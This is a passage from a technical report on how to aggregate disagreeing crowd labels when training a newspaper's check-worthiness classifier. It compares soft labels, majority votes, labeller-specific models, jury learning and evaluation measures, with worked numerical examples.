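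The difference matters when the model can't distinguish two claims and so has to give them the same score. Suppose one claim has two labels, both yes, and the other has 14 labels, seven of them yes. Training on the individual labels gives a score of 9/16, or about 0.56, while training on the two means gives 0.75.

If the number of labels per claim varies by accident, for example because some labellers dropped out, it makes sense to give more weight to claims with more labels, because their means are less noisy. It makes less sense if the number of labels depends on the answers. Arslan and colleagues stopped collecting ClaimBuster labels for a sentence once at least two reliable participants had chosen the same category and they made up more than half of those who had answered. About 93 per cent of sentences needed only two or three labels, but some took up to 18. Using each label as a separate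 training example would therefore give the most weight to the most disputed sentences.

Stopping early also distorts the means. In a yes-or-no version of the rule, two people label each claim and a third joins only if they disagree. Among claims that 60 per cent of the pool want checked, about 36 per cent will get a mean of 1, 29 per cent a mean of 2/3, 19 per cent a mean of 1/3 and 16 per cent a mean of 0. These average 0.616 instead of 0.6. For claims with 90 per cent support, the average is 0.924 instead of 0.9. The error is small, but it always makes opinion look more one-sided than it is. Fixing the number of labels in advance avoids it.

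### How majority vote exaggerates agreement

Suppose the newspaper has a thousand similar claims, each of which 60 per cent of residents want checked. If five random residents vote on each claim, about 683 claims will get a majority for yes. A model trained on these majorities that can't tell the claims apart will learn to score them all at 0.68. With more voters per claim, more claims will get a majority for yes, so the score will rise further above the 0.6 it is supposed to represent.

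| Labellers per claim | Majority says yes, 60% support | Majority says yes, 20% support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 68% | 6% |
| 25 | 85% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 98% | practically never |

The expected mean stays at 0.6 or 0.2 however many people vote, and extra labels only reduce the sampling error. With majority vote, adding more labels makes the target a worse estimate of public opinion. Given enough labels, a claim that one resident in five wants checked almost always gets the same target as a claim that nobody wants checked.

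This is fine if the builder wants to know which answer would win a vote, since a model that scores a claim at 0.85 is then correctly predicting the result of a 25-person vote. It is a mistake to read that score as the share of people who would say yes.

### The theory of Cheng, Asi and Duchi

The earlier comparison of labelling budgets drew on a theory by Cheng and colleagues, who revised their paper in October 2026. Their basic model has three steps:

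1. A list of numbers, x, describes each claim. One number might record whether it contains a statistic, another whether it mentions health.
2. A list of weights, θ, says how much each feature matters. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the claim's strength, t.
3. Each labeller independently says yes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is above 0.5 if t is positive and below 0.5 if it is negative.

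The classifier has to estimate θ, which has a direction and a length. The direction, meaning the relative size of the weights, determines which claims score above 0.5. The length determines how far scores lie from 0.5. Doubling every weight turns a score of 0.6 into 0.69 and leaves the order of the claims unchanged. A model that gets the direction right but the length wrong can therefore classify claims well and still be badly calibrated.

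The team compared training on all the labels with training on majority votes. By the proof above, training on all the labels is the same as training on their mean. The table gives their results for a large number of claims whose features follow a normal distribution. "Right curve" means that the formula in step 3 matches how the labellers behave.

| | All labels, or their mean | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
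| Right curve: variance of the direction | shrinks as 1/m | shrinks as 1/√m |
| Right curve: length compared with the truth | correct | grows as √m |
| Wrong curve: variance of the direction | stops shrinking as m grows | shrinks as 1/√m |
| Wrong curve: length compared with the truth | off by a roughly constant factor | grows as √m |

The length grows because majority vote exaggerates the scores, as the previous table shows. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a strength of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. With 25 labellers, majority vote raises that score to 0.85, which corresponds to a strength of about 1.7, roughly four times as much.

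A model trained on majority votes learns the direction more slowly because lopsided votes give little information about where the dividing line lies. With 100 labellers, the majority's answer is nearly certain unless each labeller's chance of answering yes is between about 40% and 60%. In general, with m labellers, only about 1/√m of the claims are close enough to the dividing line to be informative.

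How much worse majority vote does than using all the labels depends on how many claims are close calls. Suppose the share of claims whose support is within a small distance ε of half is proportional to ε to the power β. The variance under majority vote then changes as m to the power β/2 − 1. If close calls are very common, β is near 0 and majority vote does almost as well as using all the labels. The normal distribution in the table gives β = 1. If β is above 2, close calls are so rare that extra voters make majority vote less stable, because the votes look almost perfectly predictable and the model's weights can grow without limit.

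#### When majority vote is more robust

Majority vote is less affected by a wrong curve, such as one that ignores careless labelling. If a tenth of labellers click at random, support for even the strongest claim will level off around 95 per cent, while the formula in step 3 keeps rising towards 100. A model trained on all the labels is fitted to every one of those percentages, and the formula can't match them all. Training on enough claims still finds the right direction, but beyond some point extra labels on the same claims stop helping.

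Majority vote requires much less of the model because it keeps only whether most of each claim's labels were yes. The clicking changes the size of the majorities, but not which side usually wins. Going from 16 to 64 labels per claim would still halve the variance of the direction.

This favours majority vote only if the newspaper wants a yes or no and has many labels per claim, and even then the scores are badly exaggerated. Cheng and colleagues also show that estimating the labellers' real curves from the data, then training on all the labels, avoids the trade-off and restores the faster 1/m rate.

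A builder who receives only majority votes can't correct the scores without knowing how the votes were taken. If 68 per cent of a group of similar claims have a positive label, support for each claim, meaning the share of labellers who would say yes, could be 68 per cent with one labeller per claim, 60 per cent with five or about 55 per cent with 25. Cheng and colleagues proved a general version of this. Even when the builder knows the number of voters, large panels make the original shares hard to recover, because 101 people will almost always produce a yes whether support is 70 or 90 per cent.

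#### The assumption that labellers share one classifier

All these results assume that the labellers share the same θ. Some labellers can be more consistent than others, but they must all lean towards the same answer on each claim.

The passport claim violates this assumption. Its strength would have to be positive for immigrants, 80 per cent of whom want it checked, and negative for other residents, only 20 per cent of whom do. The town therefore has at least two sets of weights, so the classifier has no single direction to recover. Mixing the groups doesn't generally solve the problem, because the average of two curves that depend on different features need not follow any one set of weights.

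Majority vote is therefore not robust when the public is divided. In a representative pool, where 26 per cent want the passport claim checked, most of a five-person panel says yes 11 per cent of the time, and most of a 25-person panel less than 1 per cent of the time. Majority vote recovers the larger group's view and treats the rest as noise. The proof about averaging still holds, because it doesn't depend on how people reach their answers. The mean of 0.26 correctly describes the town as a whole, although it describes neither group.

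### What a mean of 0.5 conceals

Suppose ten residents label a claim and five say yes. All ten may have found it borderline and could easily have answered the other way. Or the five who said yes may be parents who are sure the claim matters, while the other five have no children and are sure it doesn't. The target is 0.5 in both cases, but the newspaper might want to respond to them differently. It could rewrite a confusing claim or add context for people who are unsure, but this would probably help less if they had already made up their minds.

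Asking the same people again would help show whether they are torn or have firm views. If everybody is torn, about half will change their answer, while people with firm views will repeat it. The newspaper already repeats ten claims to catch careless labellers, and these could be used for this too, if the reading questions have first ruled out carelessness.

The newspaper could also let people answer "unsure" instead of yes or no. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) describes an image-labelling method that does this and records the share of "unsure" answers as a second number alongside the soft label. If the newspaper counted "unsure" as half a yes, ten unsure residents would produce a mean of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1, while five yeses and five noes would produce the same mean with an uncertainty of 0.

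A graded scale can reveal opposing camps without a second round. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) measures polarisation by checking for a second peak in the ratings. The measure is the largest rise on the way from the main peak to either end of the scale, divided by the height of the main peak. Suppose 40 per cent of people rate a claim 1 out of 5, 10 per cent rate it 2, 10 per cent rate it 4 and 40 per cent rate it 5. The rise from 4 to 5 is 0.3, so polarisation is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If instead 60 per cent choose 3 and 20 per cent each choose 2 and 4, the average rating is 3, as in the first case, but there is no second peak, so polarisation is 0.

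This measure doesn't work for yes-or-no answers, because two neighbouring columns can't have a dip between them. The newspaper would have to compare groups directly. In a simulated example of a misogynistic comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found polarisation of 0.62 among all labellers, but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men. So the split was partly between the sexes, though men also disagreed with each other.

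Groups have to be compared claim by claim, because their disagreements can cancel out in overall rates. If immigrants want only the passport claim checked and other residents want only a parking claim checked, each group says yes to half the claims, even though the groups disagree about both. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos show the same cancellation with two simulated comments and advise against pooling answers across items.

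They also report that in two datasets with about five labels per comment, some comments remained polarised however they divided the labellers, while in two datasets with around 70 or more, they always found a group that was not polarised. This contrast is less telling than it looks because they accepted any group of three or more, and it is easy to find three people who agree in a large crowd. A more useful finding for the newspaper is that their estimates of polarisation improved little beyond 20 labellers per item.

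Even if a model makes a separate prediction for each labeller, averaging those predictions at the end can erase minority views the model had learned, as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out.

### What a cut-off of 0.5 means

Many builders assume that a score above 0.5 means "probably check-worthy", and send those claims to a fact-checker. The assumption is correct for a prescriptive question if the probabilities are reliable. For a question of opinion, the meaning of the score depends on the rule that produced the targets. The table shows how much support a claim needs to reach 0.5, if the model has learned its targets accurately and the labellers are a random sample of the pool.

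| Aggregation rule | Support needed, 5 labellers | Support needed, 25 labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50% | 50% |
| Majority vote | 50% | 50% |
| Any-yes | 13% | 3% |
| Unanimity | 87% | 97% |

The mean and majority vote agree at a cut-off of 0.5, so a builder who only uses that cut-off may see little difference between them, but they differ at other cut-offs. If the newspaper wants to check every claim that at least 30 per cent of residents care about, it can set the cut-off at 0.3 for a model trained on means. For a model trained on majority votes, the right cut-off would be 0.16 with five labellers per claim and 0.02 with 25. Scores that low are hard to estimate, and the builder would have to know how many people labelled each claim to choose the cut-off.

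A cut-off of 0.5 is also a judgement about costs. Suppose a resident who wanted a check loses c times as much when the newspaper skips it as a resident who didn't want it loses when the newspaper wastes its time. If a share p wanted the check, skipping it costs p × c and doing it costs 1 − p. Checking is better when

p > 1/(1 + c)

The cut-off is 0.5 only if c = 1. If missing a wanted check is four times as bad as making an unwanted one (c = 4), the cut-off falls to 0.2. The formula adds up everybody's losses as if they were comparable, so we can't use it to decide whether a serious harm to a few people outweighs a small inconvenience to many.

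The cut-off also has no connection to how many claims the newspaper can check. If every resident wants one claim in ten checked but they all want different ones, most claims will score about 0.1 and none may reach 0.5. The newspaper would then check nothing, although every resident wanted some claims checked. The debate data come close to this, with only 57 sentences passing a majority vote when the average organisation had checked 186.

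If the newspaper ranked the claims and checked as many as it could each day, it would use all its checking time, but the same minority could still lose every time. Bachmann and colleagues describe proportionality as a remedy, under which a group that makes up 10 per cent of the people should be able to influence at least 10 per cent of the decisions. The newspaper could reserve one check in ten for the claims that immigrants rank highest. This would require a separate score for immigrants, which a single averaged target can't provide.

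## Soft targets against majority votes in trained models

In theory, a model trained on the mean of people's answers (a soft label) learns what share of people would say yes, while a model trained on majority votes exaggerates the majority's share. Experiments with real labels mostly support this. Soft labels bring a model's scores closer to the spread of people's answers, usually without much change in how often it picks the majority's answer. The most careful comparisons used other judgements, such as how polite a message is, so the size of the effect for check-worthiness is uncertain.

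### Changing only the target

Singh and colleagues compared the two targets on three datasets. ChaosNLI contains the 3,113 sentence pairs that Kohli also used, and 100 people judged each pair. POPQUORN contains 3,700 texts, each with about seven politeness ratings. The third dataset consists of 1,103 small photographs from CIFAR-10H, where about 50 people sorted each photograph into one of ten categories, such as cat or ship. The team chose photographs on which agreement ranged from nearly unanimous to very low.

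The team used existing AI models, without changing them, to turn each item into a list of numbers. They then trained two versions of a small network on those numbers, one to predict the majority's category and the other to predict the share of labellers who chose each category. They tuned the training settings separately for each version, then trained each one ten times from different random starting points.

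Accuracy here means how often the model's top category matches the majority's. The other measure, KL divergence, is the part of the log loss that better training could remove. If a share p of people say yes to a claim and the model gives it a score s, the divergence is

p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s))

This is 0 when the score equals the share, and 0.31 when 60 per cent say yes and the model's score is 0.9.

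| Dataset | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, majority vote | Divergence, soft labels | Reduction in divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

Accuracy rose on ChaosNLI and didn't change significantly on the other two datasets, while divergence fell on all three, by an average of about 20 per cent. The paper's abstract gives an average of 32 per cent, but divergence fell by that much only on the photographs.

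The paper also suggests that the benefit grows with the number of labels per item. Its divergence results don't support this, since ChaosNLI had the most labels but the smallest reduction. Kohli's experiment is better evidence, because it varied the number of labels within one dataset.

Training on soft labels minimises KL divergence directly, so it has a built-in advantage on that measure. The results for accuracy and uncertainty are more informative. Accuracy didn't suffer, and the models' uncertainty tracked the labellers' disagreement more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs. Even the higher correlations leave most of the variation in disagreement unexplained.

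### Changing the number of labellers

Cheng and colleagues tested their theory on BlueBirds, a set of 108 photographs of two similar bird species, with labels from 39 crowd workers for each photograph. For every number of labellers from 1 to 35, they trained one simple classifier on all the labels and another on majority votes, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Extra labellers reduced both classifiers' mistakes on new photographs, but the classifier trained on all the labels made fewer mistakes and had better-calibrated scores.

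On the full CIFAR-10H collection, the two methods performed almost equally well. More than 80 per cent of those photographs had unanimous labels, which make the mean and the majority vote the same target. When the team kept only 441 photographs on which at most 90 per cent of labellers agreed, training on all the labels again did better. Majority votes therefore do little harm when nearly everybody agrees, but labellers seldom agree that closely about check-worthiness.

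*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* found a similar pattern with handwritten digits. Replacing new majority labels with soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy on a set of ambiguous digits, but much less on MNIST, a standard set in which most digits are easy to read.

Cheng and colleagues also simulated labellers with an image classifier to test whether more sophisticated aggregation could match training on all the separate labels. Dawid–Skene and a related method beat majority vote, and both did better when the builder trained on their estimated probabilities instead of their single best answers. Training on all the separate labels still did best. But the simulated labellers followed the same formula as the classifier and shared one underlying view, so this experiment provides little evidence about a divided public.

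### Claims and ambiguous evidence

*AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to fact-checking, although its labels concern truth rather than importance. It uses 10,722 real claims, made from yes-or-no questions that people had searched for. Labellers judged whether passages from Wikipedia supported each claim, refuted it or did neither. According to one passage, people in Britain can legally keep skunks as pets without a licence. Of the seven people who compared it with the claim "You cannot have a skunk as a pet", five said it refuted the claim, one said it supported it and one was neutral.

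The researchers trained the same language model in several ways and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows how well the models did when given the whole passage. The match is 1 minus the share of probability that the model placed on different answers from the labellers. The uncertainty gap measures how far the model's uncertainty was from theirs, and F1 measures how well it identified the verdicts that at least 20 per cent of them chose.

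| Training method | Match with labellers (higher is better) | Uncertainty gap (lower is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per passage | 0.765 | 0.302 | 78.2 |
| One verdict, then rescaled | 0.783 | 0.264 | 80.1 |
| Every plausible verdict | 0.795 | 0.249 | 88.4 |
| Soft labels | 0.826 | 0.228 | 86.7 |

Models trained on soft labels matched people's answers most closely, while models trained on every plausible verdict had the highest F1. Each method did best on the measure closest to its training objective.

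The second row is a fairer comparison for soft labels than the first, because it uses temperature scaling to correct exaggerated scores. This method divides the log-odds of every score by one constant, which the researchers chose by comparing scores with labellers' answers on claims kept out of training. In the earlier example, where 25 voters turned a score of 0.6 into 0.85, dividing the log-odds by about four would bring the score back to 0.6.

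Rescaling closed about 30 per cent of the gap in match between models trained on one verdict and models trained on soft labels. When the researchers gave the models the correct evidence sentences instead of the whole passage, it closed about 66 per cent. So part of the advantage of soft labels is a simple correction for overconfidence, which a builder can apply with little extra work to a model already trained on majority votes. The newspaper could collect several labels each for a few hundred claims and use them to choose the rescaling constant. Rescaling can't close the rest of the gap, because it applies the same constant to every claim and leaves their order unchanged.

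Glockner and colleagues also tested the effect of discarding difficult examples. They trained one soft-label model on all the examples and another only on those that no labeller had marked as uncertain. On the uncertain examples, the model trained on everything had a match of 0.751, compared with 0.642 for the other. On the clear examples, it did slightly worse, at 0.905 compared with 0.928. A newspaper that removed every disputed claim from its training data would probably get a model that did badly on the claims where the newspaper most needed help.

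### When majority votes do as well

Majority votes do best when the test counts only the winning answer, but soft labels scored higher in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026). Five people judged whether each of 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration made an argument that left a premise or conclusion unstated. With a cut-off of 0.5, soft labels gave an F1 of 67.1 and majority votes gave 62.7. Tuning the cut-off for the majority-vote model raised its F1 to 66.2.

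Most of the original gap therefore came from a badly placed cut-off. The majority-vote model also gave extra weight to the rarer category during training, which inflated its scores, so the votes weren't the only reason the cut-off needed tuning. A builder who only needs a yes or no, and has labelled claims for choosing the cut-off, may gain little from soft labels.

In two studies of emotion labels, training on soft labels brought models closer to the labellers' answers but made little difference to classification scores. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), the average score for finding the most popular emotion was 73.1 per cent with hard labels and 73.6 per cent with soft ones. Divergence from the labellers' votes fell from 1.22 with hard labels to 0.51 with soft ones. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), the hard-label model had a slightly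 higher F1, 61.6 compared with 60.7, but the soft-label model matched the labellers' answers better.

*Perspectives in Play* (2025), by contrast, reports that soft labels gave higher F1 scores as well as a closer match with people's answers across hate speech, abusive language, irony and political stance. The paper treats the model's lower confidence about irony and stance as a weakness, but if people disagree about whether a post is ironic, a less confident model may reflect their answers more accurately.

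*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing 14 training methods on six datasets with six measures. Training on separate labels or on soft labels often did best. The two are the same method when they use log loss and every item has the same number of labels, so it makes sense that they would do similarly well.

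The theory predicts that majority votes can also have an advantage when the model has the wrong form and each claim has many labels, but none of these experiments isolates that case. For a prescriptive question, an adjudicator's hard label is usually the better target.

#### Using one vote at a time

When each item has few labels, the mean of the votes may be a worse training target than the individual votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10H in three main ways: on the mean, on the majority vote, and on one person's vote, drawn at random for each photograph on every pass through the data. Over many passes, the third method uses each answer in proportion to the number of people who gave it, so on average it minimises the same loss as training on the mean.

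With all the labels, random votes and means gave nearly identical log losses on people's answers, 0.505 and 0.510, compared with 0.728 for majority votes. With only five labels per photograph, random votes did better than means, at 0.560 compared with 0.586. One plausible reason is that a large network can memorise a fixed noisy target, such as 3/5, more easily than one that keeps changing. When the researchers changed the votes only every 50 passes, the loss rose to 0.669.

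The experiment with few labels used photographs and only five training runs. It is still useful to the newspaper, which plans to collect five labels per claim, because trying random votes requires only another training run. The training needs to keep drawing new votes, since sticking with one vote per claim would waste the other four.

#### Two pitfalls of soft labels

Some researchers compute soft labels by applying a formula called softmax to the vote counts instead of taking the share of votes. For three yeses and two noes, softmax gives "yes" a value of e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.73 instead of 0.6. A model trained on that target will exaggerate how much the labellers agreed. Glockner and colleagues found in early experiments that plain shares worked best on their data. Anyone who reuses someone else's soft labels should check how they were calculated.

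The other problem is that a single score doesn't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. A score of 0.6 may mean that the model predicts a 3–2 split, or that it predicts near-unanimity but can't determine whether the answer will be yes or no. Pastor and Oostdijk addressed this by training a model to predict the number of yes votes. For each tweet, it outputs two numbers, a and b, which together determine how likely each level of support is. The expected support is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b means less uncertainty about the level of support.

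If one claim has a = 6 and b = 4, and another has a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, expected support is 0.6 for both. The chance that five voters all agree, in either direction, is 15 per cent for the first claim and 51 per cent for the second. The newspaper could treat the first claim as divisive and collect more labels for the second.

This model had about the same F1 as the one trained on soft labels in the ordinary way, 67.5 compared with 67.1, but the average distance between its scores and the share of yes votes was 13 per cent smaller. Its calibration error was 0.017, compared with 0.114. The ordinary model scored even items that every annotator had labelled yes barely above 0.5. These results come from one small dataset, but they suggest that soft labels alone don't guarantee well-calibrated scores.

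### Models that predict each labeller's answer

All the models described so far give the passport claim one score for the whole town, so none of them can show that immigrants and other residents disagree about it. A labeller-specific model keeps each labeller's answers separate during training and combines them only at the end, if at all.

Some evidence suggests that individual labellers' habits are stable enough to learn. In Pastor and Oostdijk's data, one labeller disagreed in 16.5 per cent of cases where the other four were unanimous, and another in only 1.4 per cent. The frequent dissenter disagreed almost as often when the other four were split three to one, which suggests a personal standard more than hesitation over close calls.

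#### One output per labeller

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, proposed models that predict every labeller's answer. The version that shares most of its parts works as follows:

1. A language model turns the claim into a list of numbers, which is the same for every labeller.
2. Each labeller has a separate set of weights, which turns those numbers into a score for that person.
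3. Training compares each score with that person's label. Labellers who never saw the claim are left out of the loss for that claim.
4. For a new claim, the model predicts a score for every labeller. The builder can average the scores, average them within groups or look at how far they spread.

A simpler alternative is to train a separate model for each labeller. This takes more computing power, and nothing learned from one labeller's answers helps to predict another's.

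Either way, the builder needs many labels from each person. If the newspaper spreads five labels for each of 1,500 claims among 300 residents, each person gives only 25. With 30 residents, each gives 250, but only about three of them will be immigrants if the pool is representative. The newspaper has to choose between learning individuals' habits well and including enough people to reflect the town.

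The builder should also average the predicted probabilities without first turning each one into a yes or no. Suppose the model correctly learns that each immigrant has an 80 per cent chance of wanting the passport claim checked and everyone else a 20 per cent chance. Averaging those probabilities gives 0.26 for the town. If the builder turns each prediction into a yes or no first, every immigrant counts as a yes and everyone else as a no, and the average is 0.1.

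#### Jury learning

In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the builder decides whose opinions the output should represent. It has four steps:

1. The builder records each labeller's background as well as their answers.
2. The model learns to predict an answer from the text, the individual labeller and that person's background.
3. The builder sets the make-up of a jury, such as five immigrants and five other residents, and the system draws suitable labellers from the dataset.
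4. The model predicts how each juror would answer and combines the predictions. Drawing many juries reduces the influence of any one person.

For the passport claim, a jury of one immigrant and nine other residents would match the representative pool's average, while a jury with five of each would match the stratified pool's. The newspaper could switch from a representative to a stratified jury without collecting new labels or retraining the model, and it could publish the composition it chose. With a single mean, the builder has to settle the composition when combining the labels.

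If the newspaper only wants an average, one score for each group would work as well and need less data. Predicting individuals' answers is more useful when the newspaper also wants to know how much people within a group disagree. But jury learning can't supply opinions missing from the dataset. If the dataset has only one immigrant labeller, a jury with five immigrant seats will repeat that person's predicted opinion five times. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method also needs personal details such as race, politics and religion, which many datasets don't record and some labellers won't want to give.

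#### Clusters of labellers who agree

Belay and colleagues group people by their answers, so they need only an anonymous identity number for each labeller. Their method has five steps:

1. For every pair of labellers, measure their agreement on the items both have labelled.
2. Put people who tend to agree into the same cluster, usually with three clusters in total.
3. For each item, take the majority answer within each cluster, and ask another labeller to break any tie.
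4. Train a model to predict each cluster's answer.
5. Take a majority vote of the predicted answers.

Clusters help when a few people did most of the labelling. In one dataset of tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, one of the 11 labellers labelled 46 per cent of the tweets and another only 4 per cent. A model of the second person alone would have had little data to learn from.

The researchers compared three methods on 15 datasets where clustering applied, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They trained separate models for clusters of annotators, separate models for individual annotators, and a model on the overall majority vote. Cluster models had the highest F1 on nine datasets, and the other two methods each had the highest on three. Cluster models that shared one language model often did better still.

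Some of the reported gaps are too large for disagreement to explain. For hate speech in isiZulu, the majority-vote model had an F1 of 21.0, while a model that predicted each labeller's answer reached 89.7. All three labellers agreed on 81 per cent of those texts, so the two models trained on very similar labels. The majority-vote model probably failed to train properly, and a few such failures could make the average benefit look much larger than it is.

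The study also scored every model against the overall majority's answer, so it doesn't show whether clusters preserve minority opinions. Step 3 removes dissent within a cluster, and step 5 lets two clusters outvote the third. Each cluster gets one vote whatever its size, as in a stratified pool, but an algorithm chooses the groups. The newspaper would find it hard to explain to residents why those groups should count equally. It could avoid steps 3 and 5 by training on each cluster's mean and reporting the clusters' scores separately.

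| Method | What it keeps that a mean loses | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One output per labeller | each person's habits | many labels from every person |
| Jury learning | how answers vary between and within known groups | labellers' backgrounds, and several people from every group |
| Clusters | differences between camps that nobody has named | identity numbers, and many claims that pairs of people have both labelled |

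### How to test a model when people disagree

Researchers usually test classifiers with F1 against majority labels. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that researchers need to account for disagreement when testing models, as well as when collecting data and training. F1 depends only on which side of the cut-off a score falls, so a model gains nothing by reporting a split between annotators and can score lower for doing so.

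Suppose three of five residents want a claim checked, and one model scores the claim 0.48 while another scores it 0.99. Under F1 with a cut-off of 0.5, the first model is wrong and the second is right, although the first model's score is 0.12 away from the 0.6 share of yes votes and the second's is 0.39 away.

Even a perfect model would lose marks when tested against majority votes. If 60 per cent of residents want a claim checked, a panel of five will vote no 32 per cent of the time, and the model's correct score of 0.6 then counts as a mistake under F1. This may help explain why no model in Pastor and Oostdijk's study scored far above 67, even with more training data. Ties are a worse problem. In the speech study, the test gave credit for only one of the tied emotions, so a model that correctly divided its probability between them could lose marks.

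The better alternatives are distribution measures, which compare the model's scores with the shares of people who gave each answer, and per-labeller measures, which compare its predictions with each person's answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a research competition that used both. LeWiDi stands for Learning with Disagreements, and 15 teams entered in 2025.

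| What the competition tested | Yes-or-no answers or categories | Ratings on a scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of people giving each answer | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
| Each labeller's answer | share of answers predicted wrongly | average distance from the true rating, as a share of the scale |

Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares. If 60 per cent of people said yes and the model predicts 80 per cent, the gap is 0.2 for yes and 0.2 for no, so the distance is 0.4. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If everyone rates a post 4 out of 6, a model that is certain of 5 has a distance of 1, and a model that is certain of 1 has a distance of 3. Manhattan distance is 2 for both.

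The organisers replaced log loss with these distances because earlier research had found that log loss behaved counterintuitively. But for yes-or-no answers, Manhattan distance is twice the absolute distance, so it can also rank the wrong model higher when labels are few. This can happen even with five labels per claim. If 90 per cent of people would say yes, the correct score of 0.9 has a larger average distance (0.24) than a score of 1 (0.20).

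Per-labeller error has a different weakness. If everyone could easily answer either way on a claim, no model can predict more than about half the answers, so a high error rate may reflect the people more than the model. In a representative pool, predicting no for everybody on the passport claim would be right 74 per cent of the time but wrong for everyone who answered yes, so the newspaper should calculate the error for each group separately.

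### What the LeWiDi results showed

The competition used four datasets. The table compares the best result on each with a baseline that always gave the most common answer or distribution in the training data.

| Dataset | Labellers | Average labels per labeller | Improvement in predicting shares | Improvement in predicting individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6 | 872 | 37 | 36% | 35% |
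| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 186 | 19% | 9% |
| Paraphrases, rated from −5 to 5 | 4 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| Whether one text follows from another | 4 | 483 | 61% | 64% |

The largest improvements were on the two datasets where the same four people labelled everything. Those people had also written explanations of their answers, and the leading systems used these explanations. A newspaper without them can't count on the same results. Its data would look more like the irony dataset, which has yes-or-no answers, about five labels per item and hundreds of labellers. On that dataset, only the winning team predicted individuals' answers significantly better than the baseline.

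The three teams that predicted shares best overall all predicted individual labellers' answers first and then combined the predictions. This supports labeller-specific models even for a builder who only wants a soft label, but it isn't conclusive because the teams also used different language models and training data. On the irony dataset, a team that used no information about labellers tied for first place. It had trained its model to minimise absolute error, which suited the competition's Manhattan distance metric but is a poor way to learn the true share.

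The teams disagreed about which information on labellers helps. The overall winner put examples of each person's past answers in the language model's prompt and found that they helped a great deal, while demographic details made almost no difference. The second-placed team, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), also used examples of each person's answers to predict how that person would label. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model. Past answers seem the safer choice where a builder has enough of them, which is a reason to be cautious about juries chosen by demographic group.

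Every labeller in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a model can predict the answers of new people. The newspaper would need a model that can do this if it wanted to use its labellers' answers to represent the rest of the town.

Rankings also depended on the measure. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, compared five labeller-aware models on the same four datasets and found none consistently best, even on a single measure. On Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's photographs, a training method that blends pairs of images had the highest accuracy, 88.2 per cent compared with 86.9 for soft labels, but its calibration error was five times that of soft labels.

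The newspaper should therefore choose its measures before it compares models, based on how it will use the scores. Squared distance from residents' answers would show whether a score of 0.3 means about 30 per cent support. The newspaper should calculate this distance separately for immigrants and other residents, because a model can be accurate for the town as a whole and wrong about both groups.

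If the newspaper checks only the ten highest-ranked claims each day, it should also test how well each model picks those ten. It could have each model choose ten claims from a test set and calculate the average share of residents who wanted them checked. A model that improves F1 but not this average would not bring the newspaper's choices closer to what residents want.

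## How a different group of labellers changes the labels and the model

Even a model that learns its targets perfectly takes on the opinions of the people who supplied them. If a labeller pool contains several groups, the expected mean label on a claim is a weighted average:

mean label = Σ (group's share of the pool × share of that group who say yes)

Suppose group A makes up 75 per cent of the town and group B the other 25 per cent, and the newspaper is comparing two claims.

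| Claim | Group A says yes | Group B says yes | Mean, representative pool | Mean, stratified pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.45 |

If the newspaper had time to check only one claim, it would choose claim Y with the representative pool and claim X with the stratified pool. If b is group B's share of the pool, claim X has a mean of 0.2 + 0.7b and claim Y has a mean of 0.6 − 0.3b. The means are equal when b is 0.4, so claim X ranks first whenever group B makes up more than 40 per cent of the pool.

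Chance can also reverse the order. With five labellers per claim, a representative pool would put X ahead of Y about 21 per cent of the time. More labels would fix that error, but not the difference between the pools.

The choice of pool can reverse the order of the two claims only when the groups rank them differently. Suppose support for checking every claim were 20 points higher in group B than in group A. Adding more people from group B would raise every label by the same amount. More claims would pass a fixed cut-off, but the newspaper would still check them in the same order.

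### What the classifier can see

A classifier that reads only the text can reproduce this reversal only if the text shows which claims divide the groups. Suppose half the training claims resemble X and half resemble Y. If their wording doesn't distinguish the two kinds, the model has to give them all the same score, 0.45 with the representative pool's labels and 0.5 with the stratified pool's. Changing the pool then shifts every score slightly without changing the order.

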